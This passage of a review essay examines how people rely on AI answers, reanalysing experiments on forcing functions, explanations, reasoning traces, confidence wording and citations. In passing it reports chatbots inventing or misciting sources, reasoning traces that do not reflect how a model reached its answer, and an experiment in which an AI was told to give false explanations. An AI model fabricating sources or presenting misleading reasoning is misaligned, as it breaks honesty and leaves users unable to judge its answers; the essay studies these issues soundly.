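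They had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot only during the first third of that time, some only during the last third, some throughout, and some never. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. The average scores were:

| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Difference |
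|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than people who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, people who began alone did better on average, but no two groups differed significantly. There is stronger evidence that the effect of when people had the chatbot depended on how long they had for the task. An extra 20 minutes greatly helped people who began alone but barely helped people who could use the chatbot only at the start.

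A possible reason is that people with the chatbot opened fewer documents. Among those given 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.42 documents while writing, against 3.63 for people who never had it. Those with the chatbot also remembered less of the documents afterwards and were worse at judging which ones were trustworthy, with 34% of their ratings correct against 44% for those without it. Zhi and colleagues urge caution about the trustworthiness result because the differences were small, but it is the measure closest to checking. It suggests that people who could always ask the chatbot paid less attention to where its material came from.

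With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot at the end gave about as many arguments as people who never had it, but covered both sides more evenly. Eight of those with late access had written only arguments against the company's offer, then added arguments for it that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. Because they had already written a draft, they could use the chatbot to find what they had missed.

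The experiment supports the claim that, given enough time, thinking before consulting an AI can leave people with more material of their own to judge its answers by. It didn't test whether people can tell right AI answers from wrong ones, because the chatbot answered from the seven documents and the researchers found no case in their tests where it misrepresented them.

### What people like

Buçinca and colleagues found a trade-off between how well forcing functions work and how much people like them, but it was less clear-cut than is often claimed. People rated the forcing functions as more complex than simple explanations, 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted the AI a little less and were a little less keen to use the system often, but neither difference was significant. They did not find the task harder with forcing functions than with simple explanations, and they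 found it hardest with no AI at all.

The evidence for the trade-off comes mainly from correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked the system less tended to perform better. An irritating interface could have made them think harder. But people who were wary of the AI for other reasons would also have followed fewer wrong suggestions and rated it lower, so the correlation doesn't show that an interface has to annoy people to make them check well.

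Adoption also looks difficult because the half of the sample that enjoys effortful thinking trusted the AI less and liked the system less with forcing functions, even though this half had the clearest gains. The other half did not mind. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter demands might suit this second group, who seem to tolerate them and may need them more, but the experiment did not test this.

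In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either alone. But the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with the button, and people found it more demanding than the assumptions exercise. Extra questions may seem more helpful because they give people more to do. Helpfulness ratings for the what-if and assumptions exercises did not differ significantly, although the abstract says users found the what-if exercise more helpful. In the interviews, six of the 12 participants preferred the assumptions exercise and four preferred the what-if exercise, so the more effective exercise was not clearly less popular.

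People may also fail to notice how an interface affects their thinking. Zhi and colleagues asked participants to assess their own critical thinking after the essay, and the answers barely varied with when the chatbot was available. A company that relied only on satisfaction ratings could easily be wrong about which steps to keep or remove.

### Is the friction worth it?

The argument for friction is that people often accept an answer immediately if the interface lets them. They can ignore an explanation beside a suggestion, but a well-chosen question makes them look at some part of the answer. When a mistake would have serious consequences, even a modest reduction in overreliance can justify a lot of irritation. Users may also benefit from prompts they dislike. Buçinca and colleagues cite classroom research in which students preferred easy, passive teaching but learned more from teaching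 that made them work.

However, the step takes the user's time on every question and helps only when the AI is wrong. Suppose she asks 100 questions and has to wait 30 seconds for each answer, for a total of 50 minutes. Suppose also the delay works as well as the forcing functions in the nutrition experiment did on average. If 25 of the answers are wrong, she will follow 12 wrong answers instead of 16, which means about 12 minutes of waiting for each mistake avoided. If only five are wrong, she will avoid less than one mistake, which works out to more than an hour of waiting per mistake avoided.

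She might also reject more right answers. The estimated loss in the nutrition experiment was five percentage points, though this is uncertain. If the loss is real and stays the same when the AI is right 95% of the time, then out of 100 suggestions she would gain about one right choice on the five bad ones and lose nearly five on the 95 good ones. Prompts that leave overall accuracy unchanged with a mediocre assistant could therefore make people less accurate with a good one, unless they help people tell right answers from wrong ones well enough to prevent that loss.

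The objection is stronger under tight deadlines, when a forced delay would be a poor feature. Among people given only 10 minutes in Zhi and colleagues' experiment, those who had to wait for the chatbot wrote the weakest essays on average, although the difference between them and people who never had it was not significant. Of those who had to wait, 38% reported making little or no use of the chatbot once it was available.

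The effect therefore depends a good deal on what the user does during the interruption. In the nutrition experiment, people had nothing to do during the wait and didn't have to think about the task. The assumptions exercise directed people to the steps of the plan, and on average they examined more than one, although the interface required only one. But these participants were paid, worked through five tasks in an hour, and could earn a bonus for good feedback. Someone doing the same exercise for the hundredth time at work may well choose the first option and move on.

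Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This would save most of the time they add and might keep the interruptions from becoming routine. But the tool would have to predict when the user is about to accept a mistake, and the AI's uncertainty is only a partial guide to that. If a chatbot wrongly stated with high confidence that a 13-amp extension lead can carry 3,900 watts, a prompt triggered by low confidence would not appear.

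## Do displayed explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Many AI tools show some reasoning with each answer. Users can skip it, unlike a compulsory question or a delay, but those who read it have something to check. Designers hope that a wrong answer's explanation will look wrong too. However, an explanation is also an argument for the answer, and people who can't judge the argument may find it convincing. They would then accept more answers, both right and wrong, without getting better at telling them apart.

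### The dispute before chatbots

Researchers first debated this question about simpler AI systems. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed experiments in which explanations had brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the AI alone was still more accurate. People could therefore have become more accurate just by trusting the AI more. To avoid this problem, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test.

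Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the review or a sentence or two defending the recommended answer to the logic question. People with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations made no significant difference. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence figure and 88% with highlighted words as well. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to make people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions, but made them somewhat more accurate on the book reviews.

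Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, replied that people decide whether checking is worth the effort. Checking an AI's list of the ingredients in a photographed meal and adding up their calories takes about as much work as estimating the total unaided, so the list gives people little reason to check. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce overreliance on the AI in easy mazes, but they did in harder ones, where checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when right answers earned more money.

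*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. For example, highlighting words in a review shows what influenced the AI's verdict, but not whether the verdict is right. A path drawn through a maze does let the user check the answer, because they can see whether it reaches the exit or runs into a wall.

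Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations. The pattern is clear, but they sorted the experiments after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement. They also acknowledge that verification is limited even in their maze example, because a path that hits a wall doesn't show that the maze has no exit.

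People can often verify only part of a chatbot's answer. In the extension-lead example, the user could add up the combined load herself but needed outside knowledge to check the lead's capacity.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested a chatbot's explanations on 308 American adults. With help from an invented assistant called Theta, each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta gave either an answer alone or an answer with a one-paragraph explanation, three clickable sources, or both. Participants saw each of these four kinds of reply twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and got no feedback.

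| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The d′ values are calculated from the agreement rates. Two are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones, so people who saw only the answer did worse than chance.

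For answers without sources, explanations raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by nearly five when it was wrong. That would be a small improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. For answers without explanations, sources raised agreement by six points when Theta was right and lowered it by ten when it was wrong, a significant difference (p = 0.002). So sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

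Reading the sources seems to have helped. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but opened none. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Most people, 189 of the 308, opened no sources. Some treated the links as a sign of credibility, and 29 people wrote that they had rejected answers that came without links.

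Kim and colleagues also found that the sources were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. Users can't always expect this, because chatbots sometimes invent sources or cite ones that don't support what they say.

In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. One participant asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT's answer used the wrong board size. The participant accepted it at first, then found the mistake by checking sources. Readers who follow the steps of an explanation like this may not notice that it starts from a false premise, because the steps themselves can be logical.

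In the experiment with Theta, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is only about half. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory replies and 83% of the wrong replies with consistent explanations (p = 0.002). The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of sources. Still, 70% is high, given that Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions.

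Some people may hardly have read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. They hid an instruction in one of the explanations, and 87% of the people who received the instruction didn't follow it. In 45% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

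Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. It also appeared in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice. Participants generally took nearly twice as long to make their final decision when the AI disagreed with them. If people look closely at explanations mainly when they disagree with the answer, they will tend to miss the mistakes that they and the AI both make.

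### Five ways to present an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested the kinds of reasoning that current chatbots display. The researchers wanted people who could follow a technical explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges.

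Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. Half the answers were wrong. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers report assigning 25 people at random to each of five groups, although the percentages imply that two groups had only 24:

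- The answer-only group saw the problem and R1's answer.
- The trace group also saw R1's full reasoning trace.
- The summary group saw a version of the trace that another model had condensed to under 250 words. Palod and colleagues chose this because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something like a summary instead of the raw trace.
- The one-sided group saw an explanation of why the answer was right. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it after R1 had answered.
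- The for-and-against group saw V3's reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

Palod and colleagues report how many answers people judged to be right, and how often those judgements were mistaken:

| Group | Answers judged right | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% |
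| For-and-against explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It differs from the overreliance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Someone who accepted all eight answers, four of which were wrong, would have a false-trust rate of 50% and an overreliance rate of 100%.

In Palod and colleagues' table, the answer-only group had the highest false-trust rate, although they write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Traces and one-sided explanations did increase acceptance in general.

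The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers give a clearer picture:

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| For-and-against explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

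This section uses the accuracy figures from the paper's appendix because they match the acceptance rates. The main text gives slightly different figures for some groups, including 60.4% accuracy with traces, the same as with for-and-against explanations. With the main text's figures, d′ would be about 0.58 for traces and 0.19 for the answer alone.

### Is arguing both sides the only thing that works?

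People were just as accurate with traces as with for-and-against explanations, and the two d′ values, which measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, were practically the same (0.54 and 0.57). Palod and colleagues conclude that only for-and-against explanations genuinely improved this ability, but their results don't support the word "only". The two groups differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers. For every 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people with traces accepted about seven more of each.

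The for-and-against, summary and trace groups all accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, though the trace group only barely did. This contradicts one argument for the claim, which is that only the for-and-against group did so. Palod and colleagues also use a score called F0.5, which counts accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one. They report that for-and-against explanations scored 0.606 and traces 0.589, but their own formula gives 0.608 for traces, which puts traces very slightly ahead.

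They also ran tests that allow for differences among people and problems, comparing each group with the for-and-against group:

- The odds of a correct judgement were almost identical with traces (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.933).
- The odds of a correct judgement were lower with the answer alone (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032).
- The odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher with one-sided explanations (odds ratio 1.73, p = 0.017).

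No other comparison of accuracy or acceptance was significant, and the two significant results are less certain than they look. In the simple comparison, for-and-against explanations raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points over the answer alone, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The confidence interval from the more complex test is suspiciously narrow. If the 384 judgements were independent, the standard error of the log odds ratio would be about 0.21, but the published interval corresponds to about 0.15. Each person made eight judgements, and accounting for that would normally make the standard error larger.

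The experiment therefore suggests that for-and-against explanations are better than a bare answer, but it provides no evidence that they are better than traces at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The difference in threshold can still matter to a designer. Suppose people accept the same shares of right and wrong answers however reliable the AI is. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they would judge 72% of its answers correctly with traces and 66% with for-and-against explanations. If it is right only 10% of the time, those figures would be 49% and 55%. The stricter threshold also helps when accepting a mistake does much more harm than rejecting a right answer.

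Arguing both sides has its own weakness, because the model has to produce a case against every answer, including the right ones. In one problem, R1 evaluated an integral correctly. The case against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as a sign error, but didn't identify any that R1 had made. A reader who can't do the calculus would learn only that mistakes are possible.

The effect may depend on how much people already know. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem:

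| Group | Accuracy if they knew the answer | Accuracy if they might solve it with time | Accuracy if they could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| For-and-against explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who were unsure were more accurate when they saw for-and-against explanations or traces, while people who thought they knew the answer were less accurate. Perhaps reading a long argument can lead people to abandon a correct judgement, but this is uncertain because few participants claimed to know an answer immediately, and those who did may have differed between groups.

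Bansal and colleagues tried an earlier version of the same idea. When the AI's confidence in its verdict on a review was below its median, they also highlighted words that supported the opposite verdict. In each set of 50 reviews, this put a counterargument beside seven of the AI's eight mistakes, but also beside 18 of its 42 correct verdicts. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, yet their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The counterarguments may have given them more reason to doubt the AI without making it easier to work out which verdict was right.

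### When an explanation seems helpful

After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model, R1, reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the for-and-against explanations, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. Yet a different model had written the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered.

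The published percentages also make it possible to reconstruct how people judged answers when they did or didn't find the reasoning helpful:

| Reasoning and rating | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, helpful | 89% | 84% | 0.20 |
| Trace, not helpful | 53% | 22% | 0.82 |
| For-and-against, helpful | 73% | 45% | 0.72 |
| For-and-against, not helpful | 52% | 50% | 0.05 |

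When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. When they didn't, they were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One possible reason is that a confusing trace can be a sign that the question is hard for the model. About 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones.

With for-and-against explanations, people judged answers more accurately when they found the explanation helpful. This supports showing both sides more strongly than the accuracy scores do, because it suggests that users might be able to tell when an explanation is useful. But the direction of cause is unclear, because people rated the explanation after judging the answer, and someone who had just rejected the answer might have called the explanation unhelpful for that reason. The samples are also small, with only 53 judgements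 in the last row.

### What does checking a reasoning trace check?

A language model generates its reasoning trace first, then generates the answer from both the problem and the trace, so the trace can influence the answer. But the trace is an output of the model's calculations rather than a record of them, so it may leave out things that affected the answer.

Suppose the woman with the extension lead tells the chatbot that she thinks the lead can carry 3,900 watts. The chatbot might use her figure and present it in its trace as a standard rating. She could read the whole trace without discovering that the chatbot got the figure from her.

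Palod and colleagues cite two papers from 2025, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* and *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful*, as evidence that models do not always follow their displayed reasoning. They also cite research, including *Beyond semantics* (2025), in which models reached correct answers after traces that didn't have to make sense to a reader. According to Palod and colleagues, such work finds only a loose connection between a correct trace and a correct answer. Some of this research comes from their own group. The research gives good reason not to assume that a trace describes how the model reached its answer, but it doesn't show that traces are usually irrelevant.

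Many users don't see the trace. In the integral problem, the summary replaced the hardest part of the solution with "After performing the necessary calculations" and the result. R1's raw trace included those calculations. So did the one-sided explanation, although V3 wrote it afterwards and not as a record of R1's reasoning. Someone who knew calculus could have checked V3's explanation more thoroughly than the summary of R1's trace.

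This supports Fok and Weld's view that faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation represents the AI's reasoning, is "largely irrelevant" to deciding whether to accept an answer. A reader who verifies every premise and step of a derivation has good grounds to accept the conclusion, however the model reached it. But she may miss a false premise, such as the wrong size for a Go board, if she checks only that the steps follow from one another.

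Finding a false step shows that the argument fails, but the answer could still be right. If the chatbot had miscalculated the lead's capacity as 3,100 watts, its advice not to run the heater and kettle together would still be correct. She still needs to test the answer independently.

Most participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment could not have checked a derivation this way, because the researchers deliberately chose problems beyond their ability. The results show how explanations affect people who can follow the general argument but can't fully verify it. People who can check each step might benefit much more from a trace, or might not need one.

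Faithfulness matters more when people use a trace to judge the system itself. A user who has checked one sound derivation may conclude that the model has a sound method and accept its next answer without reading the reasoning. That conclusion is justified only if the trace shows the method the model used. The same problem arises when an employer wants to know whether an AI rejected a job applicant fairly. The displayed reasons might all be true and relevant to the job, but checking them wouldn't show whether the applicant's age also affected the decision.

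## Which visible features of an answer do people take as signs of accuracy?

People who can't check an AI's reasoning may judge its answer by features they can see at a glance, such as its length, its links or how sure it sounds. Researchers can test this by changing one of these features while keeping the rest of the answer the same. Studies that only record which answers people prefer are weaker evidence, because an answer with many links may also be better in other ways.

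### Explanations without information

The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues tested an early form of this idea in 1978, at a library's copying machine. A researcher with five pages to copy asked to go ahead of people who were about to use the machine. 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Langer and her colleagues thought people consider the content of an explanation carefully only if something prompts them to.

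In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with a simulated nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

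| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it reached its results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups were so small that Eiband and colleagues only described the results. Even the difference between nobody and four people choosing the salad could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09 on an exact test). One of the empty explanations also included the promise that people would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal. The four people who chose the salad after seeing that explanation said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise.

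A poor explanation can also reduce confidence. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used an AI that classified images. When its explanations made little sense to a human, people underestimated its accuracy because they gave the bad explanations more weight than the accuracy they had seen.

### Length and confident wording

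*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives the best evidence about length. In the main experiment, 179 Americans each saw answers to 40 questions from one of three language models and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers kept the answer to each question the same and varied the explanation. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Every version said the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

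People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no reasoning. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by how often people rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasoning, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. These scores correspond to d′ values of roughly 0.14 and 0.25.

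Longer explanations also contain more information, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of length. Someone who knew the subject might have made good use of the extra information, but most participants did not. Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right only 33% of the time.

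Confident wording had a strong effect too. People gave the highest probabilities to answers that began with "I am sure", lower ones to those that began with "I am somewhat sure", and the lowest to those that began with "I am not sure".

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in a different task, predicting how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. With explanations, the average confidence of 28 participants rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

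### Links and citations

Designers add links to AI answers so that people can check them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that links also made people trust the answers more, whether or not the links were valid. A representative sample of 4,927 American adults saw answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. Some people saw links and others didn't, and some of the links were broken, invalid or invented. Links increased trust more among people with less education.

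People also trusted the same text less when it was labelled as AI search than as traditional search. They trusted it more when told, in a line below it, that most users had found it helpful, although the researchers had picked the percentage at random. Colouring the text to show the AI's confidence reduced trust, even when the colours indicated high confidence.

In Ding, Facciani and colleagues' *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions each and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five per answer. Some people's citations were relevant search results, while others got citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

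Even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations increased it no more than one did. Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number, but did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers. Their average trust was 7.55 out of 10 when they had inspected random citations, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. Random citations therefore seem to stop increasing trust once people inspect them. But people chose which citations to inspect, so they may already have doubted those answers. At least one of the statistical tests also treats a person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

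Both experiments measured trust, so neither shows whether people accepted more wrong answers. Kim and colleagues did measure this. In their experiment, real and relevant sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and people who opened the sources did better. A link can therefore help people who open it judge the answer, while making the answer look credible to everyone else.

People who trust an AI may be less likely to open its links. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less (r = −0.29) and the AI's explanations more (r = 0.26). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations are modest and don't show that trust causes people to skip the evidence. If it does, a link that raises trust could make people less likely to check the answer.

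### Deliberately false explanations

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using AI to choose a headline. The AI explained its suggestions in various ways, and in some cases the researchers had told it to give a false explanation.

When people rated the responses one at a time, they did not trust those with false explanations significantly less than the others (p = 0.60), or find them significantly less sensible or useful. When they ranked responses side by side, they put the false explanations lower, but they still ranked a false explanation above a response that gave no reasons and only claimed that the AI had thought carefully. People usually see one chatbot answer at a time, so the individual ratings are probably the better guide to everyday use.

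This experiment can't show that false explanations lead people to accept mistakes, because no headline was right or wrong. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that people trusted all the explanations equally. The ordinary explanations may not have been faithful either, since Sharma and colleagues only assumed that they described how the model had reached its suggestion. In Kim and colleagues' smaller study, nine of the 16 people who used ChatGPT made a similar assumption, taking its explanations as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. They had no reliable way to check this.

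### What people choose when answers differ

Several larger studies record which of two AI answers people prefer. These studies are closer to ordinary use, but the answers differ in many ways at once, so the results show only which features correlate with preference.

*Search Arena* (2025) found that people preferred answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) were almost as strongly associated with preference as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim made no significant difference. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers comparing answers to scientific questions preferred citations that were relevant and supported the claims.

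Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, allowing for differences in length and content. Researchers slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations. In a second set of 169 comparisons by people with PhD-level expertise, answers were less likely to win when their citations didn't match their reference lists. These judges may have been harder to impress than the Search Arena users because they knew the field and had access to the sources. But the two groups also judged different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

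Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, examined the wording of explanations more closely. They ran two tournaments of quizbowl, an academic trivia game, with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On the questions relevant here, each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. An AI answer picked at random was right 59% of the time.

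Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations. Software calculated 49 of them, such as length, quotation marks and the share of words that also appeared in the question. GPT-4o rated the other eight, including how well the explanation showed understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was. The researchers then tested how well each feature, on its own, predicted whether the AI was right and which of two explanations the players chose.

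Understanding of the question predicted with 76% accuracy whether the AI was right, and coherent reasoning did so with 72%. But the best predictor of the players' choices was whether an explanation contained quotation marks (70%), followed by how similar its meaning was to the question's (66%) and how many words it shared with the question (63%). These three features were poor predictors of whether the answer was right.

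This looks as if players were choosing explanations by their surface, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Because the AI was right 59% of the time, anyone could reach 59% accuracy by predicting that it was always right. The figure of 76% is therefore less impressive than it seems.
- GPT-4o may have known many of the answers. If so, it could have given explanations of right answers higher marks for understanding because it recognised the answer.
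- Some questions are harder than others. A feature that is common on easy questions would help predict whether the AI was right, but wouldn't help anyone choose between two explanations of the same question.
- Players rarely said they were relying on the explanations. When they revised an answer, they mostly followed the two AIs' agreement (55% of decisions) or their own knowledge (35%). They relied on an explanation in only 4% of cases.

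Gor and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations. Players also did better than they would have by looking only for quotation marks. When players did not know the answer, they picked out a correct AI answer 83% of the time.

Whether the explanation cited specific clues from the question was among the best predictors of both accuracy and the players' choices. In one game, one AI agreed with the players with 95% confidence, while the other, System 1, disagreed with 80% confidence. System 1's explanation drew on the text of the question. One player said "I trust [System 1's] citation more," and the team switched to its answer, which was right. However, in the appendix, all the features that GPT-4o rated, including this one, score between 44% and 58% as predictors of the players' choices. Players may have responded to good evidence, but the data show at most a weak tendency to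 do so.

### When a cue is worth following

Relying on visible features can be sensible. Nobody can check everything, and if right answers have sources more often than wrong ones do, a source is a reason to believe an answer. That reason is stronger when the gap between those two rates is wider.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, half of them right, and a user accepts only those that cite a source, without opening any of the sources.

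| How the chatbot uses sources | Right answers with a source | Wrong answers with a source | Her accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly when it has found support | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 1.68 |
| On most answers | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 55% | 0.44 |
| On every answer | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% | 0 |

In the first row, she does very well without knowing anything about the subject. In the last, she follows the same rule but accepts everything, because every answer has a source. Having a source is therefore no longer evidence of accuracy. The one-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment also accompanied every answer, right or wrong, so their presence wasn't evidence of accuracy either.

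The general rule is that seeing the cue multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue

In the first row, this ratio is 80% ÷ 20%, or 4, so even odds become four to one. In the second, it is 90% ÷ 80%, or about 1.1, so the odds hardly change. In the third, the ratio is 1, so the odds don't change.

Even an informative cue can make a bad rule when the chatbot is usually right. If the chatbot gave sources at the same rates as in the first row but was right 90% of the time, 18 of the 26 answers without a source would be right, and she would do better to accept every answer than to reject those 26. The people in Kim and colleagues' experiment who rejected answers without links would make this mistake with a reliable chatbot.

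Steyvers and colleagues' data show that phrases such as "I am sure" can become more informative when they match the model's confidence. The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to that confidence, which they could calculate from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. To simulate a chatbot that expresses its confidence accurately, they then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, participants told right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the models' ordinary explanations. However, participants did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly, since learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them which answer is right.

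Cues can also become less reliable over time. Developers train language models partly on people's choices between answers. If people choose answers with irrelevant citations almost as readily as answers with supporting ones, this training could lead models to add citations whether or not they support the answer. Using AI judges instead of people may not solve the problem. The four AI judges that Hou and colleagues tested couldn't open the sources, but they favoured varied sources more strongly than the human researchers did.

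### Could a scaffold teach people to look for structure?

A scaffold often adds the same structure to every answer. Suppose the woman with the extension lead spends a month using a panel that lists the assumptions, calculation and source behind each answer. She might learn to ask where a figure such as 3,900 watts comes from, or she might learn to treat a completed panel as a sign of accuracy and accept the figure because there is a link beside it.

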